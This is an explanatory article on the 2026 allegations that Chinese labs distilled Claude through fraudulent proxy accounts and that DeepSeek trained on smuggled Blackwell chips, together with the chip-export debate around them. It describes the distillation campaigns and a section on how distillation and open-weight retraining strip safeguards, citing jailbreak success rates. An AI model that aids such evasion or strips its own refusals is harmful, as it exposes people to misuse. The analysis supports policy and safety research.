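# The February 2026 claims that DeepSeek distilled Claude and trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

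## What was said on 23 February 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it shook stock markets with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. It publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them. On Monday 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. The same day, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced AI chips that the American company Nvidia was selling. US rules bar the export of Blackwells to China.

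Anthropic seems to have made its claim first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) is time-stamped 6 p.m. UTC, or 1 p.m. in Washington, so the claim was public by then. Reprints of the Reuters story show a date but no reliable hour, though the story grew during the day. A short early version, Holland and Alper's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, reported only on the chips. In a longer version of the same date, Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026), the official also alleges that DeepSeek drew on American companies' models, "echoing allegations made by OpenAI and Anthropic". OpenAI had taken its complaint to a House committee on 12 February, in a memo that Just Security later described. The longer version came after Anthropic's post, unless Reuters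 was referring to an older Anthropic complaint. The official may still have spoken to the reporters earlier in the day.

### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic made its case in a blog post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three labs' shares of these exchanges were very unequal.

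| Lab | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | Reasoning; grading against a rubric; censorship-safe alternatives to sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
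| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four fifths | Coding by AI agents; tool use and orchestration |

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first but attributed less than 1% of the exchanges to it. Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts it linked to each lab.

On this account, DeepSeek mostly wanted Claude's help with reasoning. Some prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. Written-out reasoning, called a chain of thought, is valuable training material because a model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A further group asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations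 away from censored topics.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It wrote that the labs got around this by using commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other American models. These services run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own interface and third-party cloud platforms, and open a new account whenever Anthropic bans an old one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This makes it hard to tell which client sent the requests, because an account with suspicious traffic may belong to a reseller with many clients.

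Anthropic nevertheless attributed each campaign to its lab with "high confidence". It relied on correlations between IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details sent with a prompt), infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For DeepSeek, it also said that traffic was synchronized across accounts, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as though one large job were being spread over many accounts, and that the metadata let it trace the accounts to specific researchers at the lab.

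The tracing to named individuals would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but they can't. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence. It released no addresses, payment records or account data. The one prompt it printed, a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst, is an approximation that Anthropic did not attribute to any lab. Anthropic also gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and named no DeepSeek model trained on the exchanges, so the post does not connect the 150,000 exchanges to the model that the official described to Reuters.

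None of the three labs had responded publicly or to journalists' requests when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Some press coverage overstated the charge. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an allegation that the labs had "violated corporate law". Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional access restrictions, and did not mention corporate law.

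### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method in the same post, but objected to distillation that breaks a provider's terms or access rules. A neutral name for that is unauthorised distillation; "illicit" and "attack" are Anthropic's words.

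Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at simple word problems. It asks a stronger model how many rolls a baker made if she sold three boxes of twelve and has five rolls left. The stronger model answers that three times twelve is 36, and 36 plus five is 41. The lab saves the question and answer, does the same with many thousands of other questions, and trains its model on the collection. A program adjusts the model's weights a little at a time, making it more likely to respond to such questions with the words the stronger model produced. The lab can do this using only the stronger model's text, without seeing its weights.

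The lab can also use the stronger model to grade answers from the lab's own model. The lab's model answers the baker question several times. One attempt stops at 36, and another reaches 41. The stronger model scores each attempt against a rubric, for example one point for the multiplication and one for adding the leftover rolls. The first attempt gets one point and the second gets two. The training program then makes answers like the higher-scoring one more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and a model that supplies the scores is called a reward model.

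Reuters and Anthropic described distillation differently that day. Reuters said that an older, more powerful model evaluates a newer one's answers. Anthropic defined distillation as training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which most readers will take to mean the stored questions and replies. The two descriptions are compatible because a score is also an output, and Anthropic said DeepSeek sought both written-out reasoning to learn from and grading that made Claude work as a reward model. Anthropic did not say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of each kind, which makes the total harder to interpret. An exchange in which Claude solves a hard problem may yield pages of text to imitate, while one in which it grades an answer may yield little more than a number.

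### The official's claims to Reuters

The fullest account of the official's claims is Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), which does not name the official. The official said without qualification that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official also said that the chips were "likely" in a cluster at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that the model "likely" also relied on distillation of models from the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the official, the US government believed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips.

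If DeepSeek was going to remove the traces, their absence from a model would not show whether the official was right about the Blackwells. Reuters did not report what the indicators were.

The official declined to say how the government got its information or how DeepSeek obtained the chips, and stressed that American policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". The official also would not discuss how the news might affect a pending decision on whether DeepSeek could buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Reuters did not report how many chips DeepSeek had or which Blackwell product they were. It is also unclear how much of the training the official meant. A large model is first trained at length on a huge body of text, then refined in shorter stages, and "trained on Blackwells" could cover all of that or only a part.

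Reuters expected the model as soon as the following week. DeepSeek released it on 24 April as V4, in two sizes called V4-Pro and V4-Flash.

Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department, which oversees export controls, did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington sent a statement opposing "drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security" and the expansive use of export controls. The passage Reuters quoted neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had Blackwells. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who had both served on President Biden's National Security Council, also commented and took the claim as true.

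The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. Reuters added a government source and presented the story as the government's confirmation that DeepSeek had the chips and had used them to train a model. Confirmation is too strong a word, because the source was one unnamed official who would not explain the basis of the claim. An official at that level may well have seen intelligence that outsiders have not, though.

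The next day, David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, raised the DeepSeek story while asking about smuggling. "Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Peters replied, according to Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026), and he called it one of his top enforcement priorities. Peters thus confirmed on the record that people were smuggling chips into China, but in the exchange as Reuters reported it, he did not confirm that DeepSeek had any of them.

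No public evidence shows that Anthropic and the administration coordinated their disclosures. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* commented on the timing but did not allege coordination. It took the series of complaints about Chinese labs as a hint that DeepSeek was about to release something strong.

### Why Washington controls AI chips

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules that cover AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the government's stated aims are to keep the American lead in advanced chips and the AI that runs on them, and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military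 ones. A large part of the worry is China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to put commercial advances to military use. Chips licensed to a civilian company could end up serving the army, so requiring the buyer to be a civilian company gives only limited protection.

The controls specifically on AI chips date from October 2022, when the United States stopped exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. McGuire, the former official whom Reuters quoted, argues for keeping the controls and explains the reasoning behind them in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Developing or running advanced models at scale takes enormous numbers of chips working together, and the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity,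 so the American lead rests on chips alone.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the limits. One was the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, which DeepSeek used for an earlier model. BIS tightened the rules in 2023 to cover the H800, and Nvidia then brought out a weaker chip, the H20. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. DeepSeek's use of Nvidia hardware is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing in itself, because whether it broke the rules depends on which chips it had and when it got them.

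The alleged location of the chips also matters legally. McGuire notes that the controls let Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the cloud but not own and operate them. By placing the cluster in Inner Mongolia, the official was alleging that the chips themselves had entered China, not that DeepSeek had rented them in another country.

### Hopper and Blackwell

The H100, H800, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell is the next generation and includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Nvidia reported that each Blackwell chip did twice the work of a Hopper on a standard test of training a language model. But Blackwell chips also cost more. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared whole clusters and took price into account. It estimated that Blackwell had an advantage of about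 1.5 times in training. For inference, which means running a finished model for its users, it found the two generations close to equal on many tasks, with Blackwell up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best.

The think tank's training figure compared costs. It meant that a lab using H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as a Blackwell one for roughly 50% more money. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025) instead summarised the figure as Blackwell being 1.5 times faster. A lab with enough Hoppers does not need Blackwells to train a strong model. In December 2025, the think tank knew of no published model trained on Blackwells.

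The advantage of a Blackwell over a Hopper would be a good deal larger than 1.5 for a lab that could train models using four-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits, but with more rounding error. Hoppers can use numbers as short as eight bits, a format called FP8, while Blackwells can go down to four bits, or FP4. An eight-bit number can take at most 256 different values and a four-bit number only 16, so it is hard to train a model in FP4 without spoiling it. As of December 2025, the think tank had seen no evidence that anyone was doing so at scale.

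### The H200 decision in February 2026

The two accusations came while Washington was arguing over a different chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the best Hopper chip. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. Reuters put the H200 at 15,840 on this measure and the H20 at 2,368. The United States had never approved the export of such a powerful American chip to China.

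The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the policy a formal rule in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed it would deny applications to send such chips to China. It would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits.

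The conditions required an exporter to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test at least a sample of every shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The US government would also take 25% of the revenue, according to The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026). Blackwell and its planned successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal.

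By late February the policy had produced no sales. Early that month the administration was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had still not accepted Washington's draft of the customer-screening requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* cited a Financial Times report that a national security review was holding up the licences and that Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew the terms. When members of the House committee asked Peters on 24 February how many H200s had gone to Chinese customers, he said his understanding was "none so far".

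H200 exports to China changed little over the following months. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

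## The case that Chinese labs evade controls on both chips and models

Many supporters of tighter controls saw the two accusations as part of the same pattern. In their view, Chinese labs are short of computing power and get round American restrictions both by obtaining the chips anyway and by extracting capabilities from models that American companies have already used their chips to train. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes distillation as the latest move in a long contest in which Washington restricts chips, Chinese companies respond by stockpiling, smuggling, setting up front companies or renting chips abroad, and Washington then restricts something else.

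Both kinds of evasion also rely on middlemen who hide the real customer. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) lists several criminal cases involving chips. In the largest, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China, allegedly using dummy servers and forged documents to fool auditors. The report also describes resellers of model access such as CloseAI, which advertises "model distillation training" as a main use of its service and seeks users whom American platforms have repeatedly banned.

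These cases are good evidence that both trades exist, but they provide little evidence about DeepSeek. The committee relied on the stories in The Information and Reuters for its account of DeepSeek's Blackwells, so its report isn't a third source. The committee also counted some lawful conduct as a way around the controls, such as ByteDance's reported use of about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

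Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that the best Chinese models stay a few months behind the best American ones. He argued that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. Copying would produce one, but so might learning from published research or getting each generation of chips late. Mahmood himself told Congress that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

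### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic tied distillation to export controls in its post of 23 February, and developed the argument in a policy paper in May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The argument runs as follows:

1. Export controls preserve an American lead in computing power, and so in AI.
2. Distillation lets a foreign lab gain capabilities without all the computing power that it took to develop them.
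3. People then mistake the lab's rapid progress for proof that export controls don't work.
4. Distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips.
5. The United States should therefore keep restricting chips, which limits both direct training and distillation.

Nearly all the evidence in the post concerns whether the labs collected Claude's outputs. Distillation requires collecting outputs, but doing so doesn't show how much the labs gained. Anthropic did not compare any model before and after training on Claude's outputs. The most suggestive detail is that MiniMax evidently thought the outputs were worth having. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

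The post asserts without support that controls preserve a lead, but other sources support the claim well. In May, Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers also complain of the chip shortage. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, quoted DeepSeek's founder to Congress: "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026).

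Anthropic named nobody who had misread the labs' progress, but the mistake is easy to imagine. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a reported training cost of about $6 million, many people wondered whether China had found a cheaper way to build AI. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman liken this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Officials in Washington thought, mistakenly, that the Soviets had more missiles than the United States, and they planned American defences badly as a result.

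But whether people are misreading the labs' progress depends on how much of it came from distillation. Anthropic wrote that the advances "depend in significant part" on American models but gave no figure. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the labs, called the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, was more sceptical. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up.

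Anthropic's claim that distillation needs advanced chips matters most for export controls, but Anthropic gave it half a sentence and no numbers. When a lab sends Claude a prompt, Claude runs on chips that belong to Anthropic or its cloud suppliers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calling distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". He thinks getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

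The lab needs its own chips to train on what it has collected, and how many depends on the kind of training. Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is a lot for the later stages of training, but developers first train a large model on trillions of words, and the computing power required rises roughly with the amount of text. Imitating Claude's answers would therefore add fairly little to the total computing power a lab needs. In reinforcement learning, however, most of the computing power goes into generating the model's own attempts, according to Lambert, and Claude can't do that part. Anthropic said that the labs also used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, and its claim about chips is much more convincing for that use.

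In its May paper, Anthropic made the claim more cautiously, saying that labs need "a minimum threshold of compute" to distil effectively. It did not estimate the threshold. If the threshold is low, a lab could reach it with the chips it already has, and tighter controls would do little to stop distillation. Anthropic can consistently hold that distillation both gets round the controls and depends on chips, because distillation can reduce a lab's need for chips without removing it. But the more it reduces that need, the less chip controls can hold back a lab that distils.

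### McGuire and Khan on the H200

Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, the two former officials whom Reuters quoted, connected the Blackwell claim to the pending H200 sales. McGuire said that if China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" export controls, the United States could not expect them to obey conditions that kept the chips away from the Chinese military.

McGuire had already criticized those conditions in January in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, noting that if an exporter falsely certified that a Chinese buyer was screening its customers, the Commerce Department had few ways to prove it. He expected DeepSeek to be among the buyers. He thought the rule might allow about a million H200s into China, which would raise the computing power installed there in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief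 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cap at 890,000 chips, estimated a similar increase, and also concluded that controlling how buyers used the chips was not feasible.

McGuire's January argument holds whether or not DeepSeek had any Blackwells. His February argument depends on the official's claim being true, and it generalises from one company to the whole Chinese industry. A licensed buyer also has more reason to follow the rules than a smuggler's customer, because it could lose its future supply. That incentive only matters if someone is likely to catch it cheating, which McGuire doubts.

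Khan told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made AI chips, and that H200 approvals would therefore be "a lifeline". The committee's figures are consistent with a shortfall. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while press reports suggested that Beijing had allowed three Chinese companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s.

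A lab might prefer Nvidia's chips even if it could buy plenty of Huawei's, so smuggling isn't clear proof of a shortage. Most Chinese AI companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and Blackwells are better chips than Huawei's. This weakens Khan's conclusion less, since H200s would help a lab whether or not there is a shortage.

### Counting distillation in chip policy

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a March memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that distillation "partially" circumvents the chip controls and proposes using those controls to penalise it. BIS would consider adding the companies responsible to its Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports of American technology need a licence. For any company it added, BIS would refuse those licences by default. A lab that used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude could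 therefore lose its chance of buying H200s.

IAPS went further in May, in a follow-up memo to *AI Distillation Attacks*. It complained that a White House memo on distillation had left out chips, and it wanted the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation whenever it set policy on exporting AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries such as China. An official reviewing an application to export H200 chips would then have to ask whether the buyer might use them to train on American models' outputs, as well as whether the army might get the chips.

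IAPS also wanted the department to consider remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in another country. It reasoned that a lab can use rented chips for distillation, or move other work onto them and free its scarce chips at home.

This proposal relies on a weaker claim than Anthropic's argument does, because officials can count distillation as one risk among several even if it isn't the main cause of Chinese progress. But IAPS took from Anthropic's post the claim that distillation at scale needs substantial computing power, and added no estimate of its own. Without one, an official could not tell how much distillation refusing a particular shipment would prevent. IAPS also acknowledged in March that people disagreed about how serious the threat was, and that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve the model trained on them, but it still recommended acting as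 a precaution.

### Whether distilled models keep their safeguards

In its other main argument, about safety, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and then, more cautiously, that they were "unlikely to retain" them. It worried that states or criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The post contains no test of any of the three labs' models.

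A distilled model will probably lack some of the original's safeguards. AI companies protect their models partly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and partly by monitoring how customers use them. The company does the monitoring itself, so a lab can't copy it by collecting the model's answers. The lab could copy the refusals, but only if its data included enough of them, and prompts about coding or data analysis would rarely produce any.

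Experiments partly support the concern. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained small models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make them safer. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. But all the small models became less safe, and the jailbreak success rate against one of them, Google's Gemma-2-2B, rose from 5% to about 20%.

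Distillation on harmless tasks can have the same effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation made models from several families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. It did not test distillation on code, mathematics or reasoning, which make up much of what the Chinese labs allegedly wanted from Claude.

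Both experiments began with models that already had safety training, and measured how much distillation weakened it. A lab could add more safety training afterwards, or deliberately distil the safeguards as well, as *SafeSteer* (2026) did. It used a teacher model that refused nearly everything, and the resulting models learned the teacher's safety behaviour but still answered harmless questions. So distillation can weaken safeguards, but the finished model's safety depends on what else the lab does.

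Anthropic's May paper cited tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI had found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that distillation was the cause, because DeepSeek may have done less safety training. Anthropic itself noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs and compare the two. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, proposed that CAISI study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and whether existing open models already pose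 the same dangers.

Much of the risk that Anthropic described comes from the open release of weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, as Anthropic pointed out in May. Even if DeepSeek had copied all of Claude's refusals before publishing the weights, a determined user could have removed those refusals. Refusals would also do little to stop the Chinese military if a lab was willing to supply it with a version without them. Inherited safeguards matter mostly for people who use a model as the lab supplies it.

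Distillation may still add to the danger by making the published model more capable. This argument is stronger than the one about lost safeguards, but it again depends on how much distillation helps. Wildeford and Bearman also describe an indirect risk. Some American companies decide whether a model is safe to release by estimating how much danger it would add to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards lowers that estimate, so an American company might release something riskier than it otherwise would.

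### The interests behind the argument

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose models undercut American ones on price, and would benefit commercially if they had fewer chips and less access to Claude. It also buys computing power in a market where, according to the House committee, chips made for China use up scarce memory and factory capacity. McGuire and Khan served in the administration that introduced the controls on AI chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, observed in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic now employs several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy.

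Anthropic's support for export controls also predates the February accusations. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published the previous April, called for tighter chip rules and more money for enforcement. Under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work", it argued that chip restrictions were DeepSeek's main constraint and forced the company to use two to four times as much power for similar results. Anthropic has thus treated DeepSeek's difficulties as evidence that controls work and its successes as evidence that the United States should enforce them harder. Both may be true, but Anthropic has not said what DeepSeek would have to achieve, and with which chips, to count as evidence against the controls.

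## The cases against that argument

The people who reject this argument have little in common. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, wanted to sell China more American chips to hold back Huawei. Chinese officials and scholars say that Chinese labs earned their progress and that American companies do what they accuse others of doing. Nathan Lambert and some other AI researchers accept much of what Anthropic alleged but object to the phrase "distillation attack", which they expect to harm American developers of open models more than it harms DeepSeek.

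### Selling chips to hold back Huawei

According to Reuters's story on DeepSeek's Blackwells, Sacks and Huang argue that shipping advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. By their logic, a lab that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, so Huawei loses sales and has less to spend on its next chip. If Washington keeps Nvidia out, every Chinese lab has to buy from Huawei, even if it dislikes the chips.

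Sacks wanted to sell China only older chips, and said in July 2025 that the United States should not sell it the best and latest ones (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The H200, which President Trump approved that December, fitted this policy because it was about 18 months behind Nvidia's newest products. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* also describes an assessment behind the decision, that Huawei already offered systems of comparable power by linking hundreds of weaker processors. On that view, the H200 would give China nothing it lacked. But the assessment was a comparison of individual systems, so it doesn't address McGuire's objection to the sales, which was about how many chips China would get.

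Huang wanted to go further. In November 2025 he still hoped to sell Blackwells in China, according to Fortune (2025). A month later he told reporters that Nvidia couldn't "degrade" the chips it sold there because the Chinese wouldn't accept them, and that restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI (Fortune, 2025). In August, Trump had come close to Huang's view by signaling that he might allow a scaled-down Blackwell for China, but he later decided to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips for American companies. The official's accusation in February therefore concerned the chip that Huang had hoped to sell to China and that Sacks's policy withheld.

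Huang made his case at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He claimed that China already has plenty of computing power. Its factories can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the best, and Huang said that such chips are roughly as good as Hoppers, on which developers trained most of today's models. Electricity is so abundant in China that a lab can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. So the ban deprives Chinese labs of little, he argued, but hands Huawei the world's second largest computing market.

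Huang also said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that they publish more open models than anyone else. As long as they use Nvidia's chips, he argued, their models will run best on those chips. If they have to switch to Huawei's, their models will run best on Chinese hardware, and people in India, Africa or the Middle East who download them will buy that hardware. He said the day DeepSeek came out first on Huawei would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

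Patel countered that Huawei's 910C chip has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and that by some estimates China has a tenth of America's computing power. Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many chips, and that Huawei had shipped "millions" in a record year. Twice as many chips would match the H200's performance only if the 910C has half of it, the top of Patel's range. The "millions" are also hard to reconcile with the American officials' estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, though Huang did not say which chips he was counting.

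Patel also asked why Chinese labs were so eager for Nvidia's products if they were already so well supplied. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei sells well during a ban, but it also implies that labs would be better off with Nvidia's chips, which is what worries McGuire. Huang largely conceded this. "Of course we're going to send them compute," he said, and argued that the benefit to American technology was worth it. The dispute is then about whether an extra model trained in China in the next few years is worse for the United States than a stronger Huawei later. Patel thought the next few years were critical, citing Anthropic's recent decision to withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding security holes in software. To address that danger, Huang proposed that American and Chinese researchers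 talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

The lock-in that Huang fears is also uncertain. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese companies from taking over those markets. Huang said moving a model between chips takes a lot of work, and that people switch computing platforms much less readily than cars. He is probably right about most customers, but the leading labs have the engineers to do that work.

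A bigger difficulty is that the plan works only if Beijing lets the chips in. Sacks acknowledged this within days of the H200 decision. He told Bloomberg, in an interview reprinted by Transport Topics, that selling lagging chips was meant to take market share from Huawei, "but I think the Chinese government has figured that out". China had already shunned the weaker H20 and was considering as much as $70 billion in support for its own chipmakers. American sales can't do much to change Huawei's incentives if the Chinese government guarantees Huawei a market. Nvidia blamed the controls, saying they had "fueled America's foreign competitors". In May 2026 Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

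Part of what Huang warned of happened within weeks of the interview. When DeepSeek's V4 came out on 24 April, Huawei showed it running on its Ascend chips, and Financial News (2026), a South Korean paper, presented this as Huang's fear coming true. But running a finished model on Huawei's chips is much easier than training one on them. The episode also does not settle who was right about the controls. Huang can say they drove DeepSeek to Huawei, and his opponents can answer that Beijing wanted independence from American chips and would have pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei anyway.

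### How Sacks and Huang answered the smuggling claim

Huang and Sacks had both dismissed smuggling well before February 2026, citing the size and weight of the hardware. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said in May 2025, according to Fortune, adding that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. In June, Sacks complained that people talked as though someone could carry the chips off in a briefcase, when they came in racks eight feet tall that "don't walk out doors". He also said it was very easy to verify that the racks were where they should be (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

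A rack is too heavy to steal, but smugglers of this sort don't need to steal anything. The dummy servers that allegedly fooled auditors in the Super Micro case also count against the claim about verification. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, compared Huang's words with several prosecutions, including one over exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. She put the value of the diverted servers in the Super Micro case at about $510 million, well below the $2.5 billion in other accounts, but even the lower figure contradicts the claim that there is no evidence. Warren and the Republican Senator Jim Banks (2026) had already complained in March that Huang's remarks may have influenced officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences.

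*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang gave shareholders a different answer in June 2026. He said data centres built on diverted chips are a dead end because smugglers can't get Nvidia's support or repairs. Large clusters do break down often, and a buyer without spare parts or technical help will get less out of one. But DeepSeek would need such a cluster only until it had trained a model, and it has engineers who are good at getting the most out of awkward hardware.

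The official's claim to Reuters put Sacks in an odd position because it came from his own administration while he was still its AI czar. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he left the post the following month, when he had used up the days he was allowed to work as a temporary government employee, and became co-chair of the president's science council. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November.

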